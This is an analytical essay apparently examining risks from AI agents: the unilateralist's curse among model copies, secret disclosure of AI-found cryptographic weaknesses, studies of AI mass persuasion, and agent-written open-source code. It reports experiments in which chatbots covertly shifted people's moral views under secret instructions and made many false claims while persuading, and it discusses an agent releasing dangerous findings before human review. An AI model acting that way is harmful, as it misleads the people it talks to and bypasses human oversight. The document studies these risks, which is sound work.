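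The first remedy Bostrom and colleagues consider is for the actors to share their evidence. This can resolve honest disagreements, but where the information itself is dangerous, sharing it may be the act they disagree about. The actors may also not know who else has the information.

Alternatively, each actor can require a higher estimated value before publishing. If an actor's estimate matters only when everyone else has decided against publishing, the actor should estimate the value of the release on that assumption. In an example where the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor should publish if the estimate is above zero. The best threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. An agent could apply such a rule without talking to anyone, but it will seldom have the good guess it needs at how many others could publish.

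The simplest remedy is to defer to a group. Each actor keeps its own opinion but follows existing rules, a majority vote, or at least its best guess of how such a vote would go. If 20 independent actors each have a 5% error rate, the chance that a majority wrongly favours a harmful release is about one in two billion. Requiring unanimous consent would be a mistake, because the curse then applies to vetoes. If each of 20 reviewers wrongly vetoes a good release 5% of the time, the group will block it 64% of the time.

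A vote among those able to publish may also leave out the people who would suffer the harm. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three actors able to go ahead are in favour, but almost all of the millions of people affected are against. They leave open the question of who should vote.

One objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably disapproved of leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that unilateral action has usually helped, and takes Bostrom and colleagues to concede that history is against them. They concede only that it isn't clear that deferring would have done better in the past, and add that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember. Even if past societies were too deferential,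 it doesn't follow that a large population of software agents will be.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often limit the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because years of testing will follow. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. An agent's blog post goes through no later testing, so any screening has to happen before publication.

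### When the actors are copies of one model

The formula assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. Twenty copies of one model have the same training, and if they also see the same document, they may all misjudge it in the same way. If their judgements were always identical, the chance that at least one copy releases the document would fall from 64% to 5%. This would remove the curse, but a vote would no longer protect against mistakes, because all 20 copies would approve the same one.

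Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their instructions differ and model outputs usually involve some randomness. The middle row below shows the result if the 20 copies share a single judgement 80% of the time and judge independently otherwise.

| How the 20 actors judge | Chance that someone publishes alone | Chance that a majority wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64% | About one in two billion |
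| Identically 80% of the time | 17% | 4% |
| Always identically | 5% | 5% |

Even in the middle case, the vote is only slightly safer than asking one copy. A shared mistake is also likely to recur whenever a similar document comes up, and a gate that runs on the same model may miss it. If a model's answer varies randomly between attempts, an operator who asks it 20 times whether to publish and stops at the first yes has the same 64% risk as 20 independent actors.

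Using models from different companies gives limited protection because they often make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions whose answers were already known. Each pair of models had errors with a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

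These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. An event that surprises everyone makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any claim of excessive agreement depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and that hard questions raise agreement by themselves. The cause of a shared error hardly matters in a vote on publishing, however, because several models may still all miss a danger that is hard to spot. A useful group therefore needs members with different information as well as different training, such as a person who knows who might misuse the document.

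### Withholding and timed disclosure

One option between publishing everything and keeping silent is to tell some people first. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the supplier, and publishes the details once a fix is ready or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. This works less well for a flaw in the mathematics behind encryption, because no single supplier can fix it, and every organisation that uses the affected method has to replace it.

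There is little reason to delay publishing an attack on a method that nobody depends on yet. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's researchers had found both attacks with an AI model. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both. Willison quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, and public attacks would show which of the new methods to trust.

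The next findings did affect systems in use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

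They did not name any affected algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Both now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, starting with critical systems.

The main reason to withhold the methods is that an attacker could use them as soon as the code ran, while even two wealthy, well-informed companies need months to replace their own cryptography. Hospitals and small businesses will probably take longer. Withholding the methods also lets the companies publish them later, whereas they could never take a publication back. Withholding was possible only because people held the results and decided what to do with them. An agent that found the same weaknesses and had permission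 to post its work could have released its findings before anyone read them.

Secrecy also hurts defenders, however, because they can't tell which of their systems to replace first. Official warnings gave them little help. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

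People filled the gap with guesses, several of which Soghoian (2026) collected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, advised assuming that the two main kinds of public-key encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, were both affected. According to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack found unclear. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian fears a rushed replacement of encryption everywhere, which would cost more than a planned one and could take down important systems.

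The advice also gave clues to the secret. *Prince: ‘assume anything that uses RSA’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 3 December the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had studied which algorithms the NSA wanted replaced and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves might be broken. Whether or not he was right, attackers can learn where to look from guidance to defenders on what to replace. The case for hiding an algorithm's name is weaker than the case for hiding the method of attack, because experts on both sides can make an educated guess at the name, while ordinary system administrators have only rumours.

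A second objection, raised in The Rupture Brief, is that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming private to two AI companies and the officials they consult. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. He also points out that a government may want to exploit a weakness before others repair it, and argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in such decisions.

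Independent review would reduce this concentration, but secrecy makes such review harder. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, points out that anyone can confirm a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. Sharing the code widely would reveal the attack, but a small trusted group could run it instead. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers mostly from universities, advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people affected. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that the group had formed by 29 November. Consulting such a group is a practical version of the deference that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, and has the advantage that its members don't all work for the companies or the government.

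The hardest objection to answer is that others may find the same weaknesses. Two companies already have, separately, and they acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones. The formula for the unilateralist's curse also applies to rediscovery. If five other laboratories each had a 20% chance of finding the weaknesses in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. Over two years it would be 89%. These figures are illustrative, but announcing that the weaknesses exist must raise the real chances, because every other laboratory would then know that a search is worthwhile.

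Rediscovery limits how long secrecy can help. If defenders need a year to replace the affected systems and a rival needs two to find the method, withholding it protects the defenders. If a rival already has the method, withholding it mostly keeps defenders from understanding their own exposure. The statement gives no date for publishing the methods. Tying publication to progress in replacing the affected systems would preserve most of the benefit of waiting and give outside cryptographers a date by which they could examine the work.

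## Persuading very large numbers of people

When an agent talks to a million people privately, outsiders see hardly any of the conversations, whereas anyone can read and answer a false post. Deleting the transcripts doesn't change what people now believe, and corrections reach them no better than they reach the readers of a post. There is also little for the agent's gate to block, because each message may be a polite argument about housing policy to someone who agreed to chat. Any harm would come months later, from a small shift of opinion across a whole population.

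### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence that AI can shift opinions comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with a partner who argued for it. Software randomly picked an AI model or a human as the partner, and nobody told the participants which. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics. The effects below are differences from that group.

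The human persuaders were skilled and had reason to try hard. The 87 selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

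| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads use AI's average over three experiments, while the last uses only the experiment with the coached debaters. Measured within each experiment, AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. During about eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' own scores improved by 1.0 point, which could be chance. In the two experiments with debaters and laypeople, the best individual human score was 9.9 points, four points below AI's average.

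In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven older studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. But four of the seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation, and several used models as old as GPT-3.

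### What remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the first three experiments to rate the same policies again. About 69% (2,782 people) did, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

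The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. Still, a shift that lasts this long is hard to explain as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

Two large experiments found that part of the persuasive effect of talking with an AI model remained after a month. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. Support moved by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, about a third of that shift remained a month later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 UK adults and 707 political issues. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o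 remained after a month.

Persuasive effects don't seem to fade at a constant rate. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but about 14% remained in the 2026 follow-up. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. The immediate reaction is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the lasting effect. It overstated AI's lasting effect almost sevenfold and suggested a human effect that wasn't detected in the follow-up.

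### The number of claims

Both teams led by Hackenburg traced AI's advantage to the number of fact-checkable claims it makes, such as a figure for rent increases. The 2025 experiments assigned the models one of eight strategies at random. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

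In 2026, AI made about 37 such claims per conversation. The average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups of human and AI persuaders. This correlation has several possible explanations. Each claim might add a little to the persuasive effect, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about, or a long list might look like a strong case.

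The claims can persuade people even when they are false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up, so operators will probably receive few complaints about false claims.

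### What a speed limit would do

The elite debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of AI that averaged 55 words per message and waited about as long as a debater before replying. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

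Limiting how fast and how much an agent could write removed 4.2 points, roughly 30% of AI's effect. The limited agent was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and it could still talk to very large numbers of people at once. A million conversations of 14 minutes add up to about 233,000 hours, or 117 years of work for a debater who puts in 2,000 hours a year. Thousands of copies of the slowed-down agent could finish them in days. Capping how many people an agent may contact would therefore probably do more to limit mass persuasion than capping how fast it writes.

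The experiment also changed message length and delay together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. A delay is easy to impose, but a long message that arrives 90 seconds late still contains all its claims. Shorter messages would contain fewer claims, but they would also make the agent worse at explaining a medical result or a contract. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. A real campaign worker could paste in prepared answers, which could narrow the gap without any limit on AI.

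### Why a small lasting effect is hard to see

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a campaign left a lasting shift of $\delta$ points. The operator surveys one group that the campaign reached and an equally large group that it didn't. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from using a 5% significance test, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The table assumes a standard deviation of 25 points.

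| What the survey tries to detect | Average shift | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| The effect straight after a conversation | 12.9 points | About 60 |
| The effect 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | About 2,700 |
| The later effect, if only one person in ten had the conversation | 0.19 points | About 270,000 |

The last row is closer to a real campaign, in which most people ignore the message. An operator who knows who took part could survey only them, but would need a comparison group of people who would also have taken part if asked.

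Some people also drop out before the later survey. If 69% answer it, as in the 2026 follow-up, getting 2,700 answers per group requires starting with about 3,900 people per group. If researchers also ask everyone's opinion before the campaign, and the earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier rating roughly halves the sample needed. They can't collect that earlier rating once the campaign has begun.

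These are manageable numbers for a large company or a government. The bigger difficulty is that a campaign reaching everyone leaves no comparison group, so even a before-and-after survey of a million people couldn't show what had caused a 1.9-point change.

A shift of that size could matter. If opinions followed a bell curve centred on the midpoint, with the same standard deviation of 25, shifting everyone by 1.9 points would move about 3% of people across the middle. But opinions about well-known politicians are rarely spread that way. A referee of the paper by Lin and colleagues pointed out that people may concede a little support without switching sides, for example by moving from 100 to 98.

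### Reasons for doubt

In these experiments, researchers paid volunteers to have a political conversation. Outside a survey, most people would close the chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues call the difficulty of keeping people engaged perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion, because the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best are also the hardest to get people to finish. If an agent messages ten million people and 1% stay for the whole conversation, a lasting shift of 1.9 points among them averages 0.019 points across the ten million.

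*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* generalizes the argument. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. So an ordinary message with a huge audience usually has more influence than a highly persuasive one with a small audience. If this is right, AI's lead over debaters matters less than who can reach a large audience.

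Findings differ on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found shifts of 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but no evidence that talking with the AI or tailoring its message worked better than a single generic message. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Their result is more convincing for political issues of the kind they tested, because their samples were large and they compared the two formats directly.

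Real campaigns also have opponents, while an experimental conversation argues one side and participants don't hear the other side afterwards. Two equally capable AI campaigns on opposite sides might largely cancel each other out. An opponent could also attack the chatbot instead of its arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people in its bias treatments rated the chatbot as less persuasive and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that just labelling a message as AI-written doesn't have this effect.

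Opposing campaigns cancel each other out only if they have similar tools. The company that makes the best model could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Two campaigns that make dozens of claims per conversation could also leave voters undecided and misinformed.

### Repeated conversations

The experiments mostly measure a single conversation on each issue, but people use chatbots repeatedly. Twelve monthly conversations on the same issue would leave a total shift of about 23 points if each added 1.9 points, or just 1.9 points if the repeats added nothing. Repetition could also annoy people and push them the other way.

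Research on partisan news shows how hard it is to tell whether repeated messages persuade people more than a single one. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) gave people one or two short articles from Fox News or MSNBC, a week apart. Some effects of a single article or video lasted at least a week. They found no reliable sign that two articles worked better than one, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. For Fox News, the 95% interval for two articles ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. They calculated that even if a second article worked as well as the first, a proper test would need 11,028 people in its simplest form and 33,083 in its fullest. AI conversations have a larger immediate effect, so testing them should take fewer people, but this advantage shrinks if the effect is measured ten months later.

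*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly AI conversations from each of 770 Italians on climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. The data can show how people's accounts of their own opinions develop over a month, but not how much of the change AI caused, because every participant talked to an AI and the changes were self-reported. Only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered made it into the final dataset, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to such conversations.

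### Influence that nobody intended

The argument about exposure applies most strongly to the chatbots that people already use. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, give an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. No campaign has to win their attention. If a popular model slightly favours one view, that bias reaches all its users, and nobody argues against it because nobody knows about it.

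Teng and colleagues tested a deliberate version of this. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. When it argued for stricter judgement, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which the researchers take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed its influence.

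The paper describes the effects as strengthening over the two weeks, but the differences between the two later ratings could be due to chance. The chatbot also pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Extreme ratings tend to drift this way when people answer twice, but the researchers report that further analysis ruled out that explanation. Because the experiment had so few participants, it is better evidence that moral judgements can change than of how much they change.

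Everyday chatbots have no such instructions, and there is less evidence about them. Teng and colleagues mention a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues, even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. The result shows that a biased tool can shift its users' attitudes while helping them write, without any debate, but it doesn't show how biased commercial products are.

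Developers can also change a model's influence without meaning to. OpenAI updated GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025. When Hackenburg and colleagues told both versions to persuade, the newer one was about 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed in training. The models that Lin and colleagues tested made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to facts.

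An unintended shift may be too small for anyone to notice. Under the same assumptions as before, detecting a shift of 0.1 points would take about 980,000 people per group. Comparing users with non-users wouldn't be a fair test, because the groups differ in age, work and much else, and users can influence the non-users they talk to. Changes in vocabulary are easier to study because recordings and texts from before chatbots were common provide a baseline. But they are weak evidence about opinion, since people can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without adopting the opinions it expresses.

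### How developers' policies treat persuasion

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, tracked four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cut the list to three and dropped persuasion. It also left persuasion out of its research categories, which cover possible severe risks that don't yet meet the criteria for tracking.

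When OpenAI announced the change, it said it would handle persuasion partly through its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. It would also restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

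A reasonable argument for the change is that a persuasive model's effect on society depends on who uses it and how many people it reaches, which a test before release can't measure. Rules on campaigning deal with reach more directly, but they apply only to people who set out to campaign, and investigations of misuse usually start after the conversations have taken place. Neither the rules nor the investigations would find a slant that nobody intended. A behavioural rule can prohibit a model from pushing a view, but checking whether the model complies requires measurement. Without the category, the framework also no longer sets a level of persuasiveness at which a release should wait for stronger safeguards.

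Hackenburg and colleagues include Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework among the warnings that AI able to out-persuade experts could be highly disruptive. But a company's rules have little force over models that anyone can download. In 2025, a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, shifted people's views by about 6 points. When the researchers added a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the effect rose to about 9 points, matching or beating the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

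## Changing open-source software that others depend on

An agent can affect people who have never heard of it by changing widely used software, whereas it needs people's attention to persuade them. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and reuse, and most programs contain a lot of it. A dependency is a piece of software that another program needs to work.

Suppose a company's invoicing program uses a free library that builds spreadsheets, and that library uses a smaller one that reads dates. An agent submits a tidier version of one of the date library's functions. The volunteer who maintains the library reads the change, runs the tests and accepts it, but the new function mishandles 29 February. If it comes out in March 2026, the next leap day is almost two years away, and by then the invoicing company has shipped the function to all its customers. Nobody at the company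 reviewed the change, and perhaps nobody there knew that the date library existed.

Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) counted 9.8 trillion downloads in 2025 from four public registries, the servers that distribute open-source packages. The total shows how much copying happens without anyone deciding to copy, but it is a poor measure of how many people a change reaches. Most of the traffic comes from indirect dependencies, abandoned packages and automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same files. Three cloud providers made 86% of the downloads from Maven Central, the main registry for Java.

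### From accepted change to embedded device

A programmer or agent proposes a change in a pull request. If a maintainer accepts the change, they merge it into the project's main code. The table shows what happens to the date function after the merge.

| Step | Who has the change | How someone can still withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Reviewers | The maintainer declines it |
| Merge | People who work from the newest code | The maintainer reverts it before the next release |
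| Release | Anyone who downloads the new version | The maintainer withdraws the version, which stops most new downloads but leaves existing copies |
| Automatic update | Every program that accepts new versions by default | Each program's maker switches to a safe version and rebuilds |
| Shipped product | The makers' customers | Each customer installs the update |
| Embedded device, such as a router | Owners who may not know what software it contains | The manufacturer issues an update, if it still supports the device |

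One person can withdraw the change for nearly everyone before the release, but afterwards thousands of people have to act separately, and many don't know they need to. Waghmare and Sufi rate committing a code change as exactly restorable in their registry, but that is true only until other people's systems have downloaded the change.

### How long faults stay hidden

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, measured how long bugs last before they are fixed in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and most servers. Kernel developers who fix a bug often add a tag naming the earlier change that caused it. Qu calculated the time from the earlier change to the fix for 125,183 such pairs. The mean was 2.1 years, the median 0.7 and the maximum 20.7. About one bug in seven lasted at least five years.

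In 2006, a developer fixed a fault that could freeze part of the networking code, but the fix introduced a slow memory leak that lasted 19 years. Triggering the leak takes about 20 minutes of running one particular test in a loop, and apparently nobody did that until 2025.

In *The Scrutiny Gradient*, Bommarito (2026) studied 22 repositories of basic Linux software and found a much longer median of 4.7 years before a fix. This figure covers only 888 security bugs with known start and fix dates and a CVE number (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). The choice of projects explains some of the gap between the two studies, since Bommarito's medians range from 1.9 years for the system manager systemd to 12.3 years for the Python language. But Bommarito's median for the kernel alone is still 3.7 years, about five times Qu's.

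The main reason is probably that ordinary bugs annoy people, who then report them, while a security flaw usually causes no trouble until somebody goes looking for it. The exact medians are somewhat uncertain, because Bommarito's paper is an unfinished draft that relies on AI-compiled records, and Qu's tags cover only about 28% of the kernel's fixes.

An earlier and larger study of security flaws gives a similar picture. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated an average lifetime of about four years for 5,914 CVEs in 11 projects, with about two years in the Chromium browser and seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so the share of flaws still in the code after $t$ years is about

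$$S(t) = e^{-t/4}$$

This gives 83% after nine months, 29% after five years and 8% after ten. An operator who watched a release for nine months and saw nothing wrong would have learned very little about flaws of this kind. Age also offers little reassurance, because on an exponential curve a flaw that has lasted five years is as likely to last another year as a new one.

All three studies can include only bugs that someone has found, which makes recent bugs look short-lived. Suppose a project introduces 100 bugs on one day, and people find half of them after one year and the other half after ten. Their average lifetime is 5.5 years, but a researcher who checks at year five will see only the first 50 and calculate an average of one year.

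Qu's data show the same effect. Bugs from 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average and bugs from 2022 only 0.8, but no bug from 2022 could have lasted ten years by 2026. Qu considers the share of bugs found within a year a fairer comparison, and it rose from 0% to 69%. Better testing tools may well have helped, but the 0% is hard to believe, because kernel developers surely fixed some of 2010's bugs within a year. They probably hadn't started tagging their fixes yet.

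### Why a published fix is not a rollback

A published fix only helps users once they install the new version, and it doesn't undo harm the fault has already caused, such as incorrect invoices sent because of a date bug or data stolen through a security flaw.

Fixes also take time to reach users. Most people get Linux from a distributor, which tests and packages the original projects' code. Bommarito found that Red Hat's fixes came a median of 25 days after the original project's fix, and Ubuntu's 101 days. The mean was over 400 days for both, because one fix in ten took more than three and a half years.

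Users of older versions may wait longest for security fixes. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,464 Linux kernel vulnerabilities (CVEs) across six long-supported versions. Developers fixed newer versions sooner and left more flaws open in older ones. The official severity score had almost no association with how quickly a flaw was fixed, so users can't assume the worst flaws get fixed first.

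The fix may be wrong too. Qu describes a kernel developer who added a missing check in January 2024 without being able to trigger a crash. A year later, a security researcher found a way around the check. Each fix is another change to widely used software, and it again takes time before anyone knows whether it works.

People can keep downloading flawed versions of open-source software years after a fix is released. In December 2021, the maintainers of the logging library Log4j released a fix for Log4Shell, a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The flaw had been in the code since 2013. Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) counted about 300 million downloads of the library in 2025, and 13% of them, nearly 40 million, still contained the flaw.

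The share varied widely by country. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* gives 29% for India, 28% for China and 9% for the United States. It also reports Sonatype's explanation that developers choose a version once and never revisit it, or don't know that one of their dependencies includes Log4j. According to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, a safer version was available for about 95% of downloads of vulnerable components.

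Sonatype runs Maven Central, so it can count downloads directly, but it also sells products that address this problem. The 40 million downloads don't measure how many computers are exposed, because one forgotten build system may fetch the old version every hour, and some programs that contain it never handle text from strangers. Even so, four years after one of the best-publicised flaws in software history, people were still building new copies of programs that contained it.

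### What agents contribute

Agents already write a noticeable share of open-source code. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) looked at about a million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation considers critical, and found that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 1,990 recent pull requests from across public GitHub and found an agent's mark on 17.8% in late November. Both figures are probably too low, because much agent-written code carries no mark.

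Many of these changes are merged without review by a second person. Amplifying found that 44% of 268 merged agent pull requests in established projects had a human reviewer other than the author.

Three studies compared what happened to agent and human code after it was merged. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that repaired earlier ones. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects, and Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, did the same in 215.

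| Study | What it measured | Agent code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull requests with a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lines changed for any reason by the end of 2025 | 28.0% | 34.5% |

The first two rows suggest that agent code probably needed more repairs, but how many more is quite uncertain. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and humans within the same projects and found that the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Xia and Miller estimated a 49% higher rate of corrective changes for agents (interval 5% to 112%).

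The third row looks better for agents, but developers change lines for many reasons, such as adding a feature. An unchanged line may be correct or may contain a fault that nobody has found.

Survival figures also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), reports 88 versions of the analysis. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the code almost never changed sooner than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on one statistical choice. When each line counted as separate evidence, Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. It did so in only three when the analysis accounted for how a single edit can change thousands of lines in a project, and shuffling the labels at random produced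 about as many.

None of these studies provides much evidence about slow faults. The kernel's median of 0.7 years is about eight months, so a 180-day window would miss more than half of the bugs in a project with a similar median. Most of the agents in these studies also date from 2025. Today's agents are much more capable and may well make fewer mistakes, but it is too early to have evidence about their slow faults.

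Review seems to help a little. Xia and Miller found that each 10-point rise in the share of pull requests merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agent code relative to human code. This is only a correlation, and the six project characteristics they tested together explained 6% of the variation between projects.

### What maintainers allow

Maintainers have introduced rules for AI-written contributions, mainly in response to the volume of work. *Beyond Banning AI* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) attributes these rules to AI making code less work to write but not less work to review. The analyst firm RedMonk compared the policies of 86 open-source organisations, which range from permissive to a ban, with some still undecided. The organisations' main concerns are quality, copyright and ethics. Some projects have banned AI-written contributions completely. The terminal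 program Ghostty accepts them if contributors disclose the use of AI and a human takes part, and matplotlib similarly requires a human to understand the code.

These rules keep out careless work and give the maintainer someone to question. They do less to prevent a fault like the leap-day error, because a person can understand a function well and still not think of 29 February. A ban is also hard to enforce when agent code isn't labeled.

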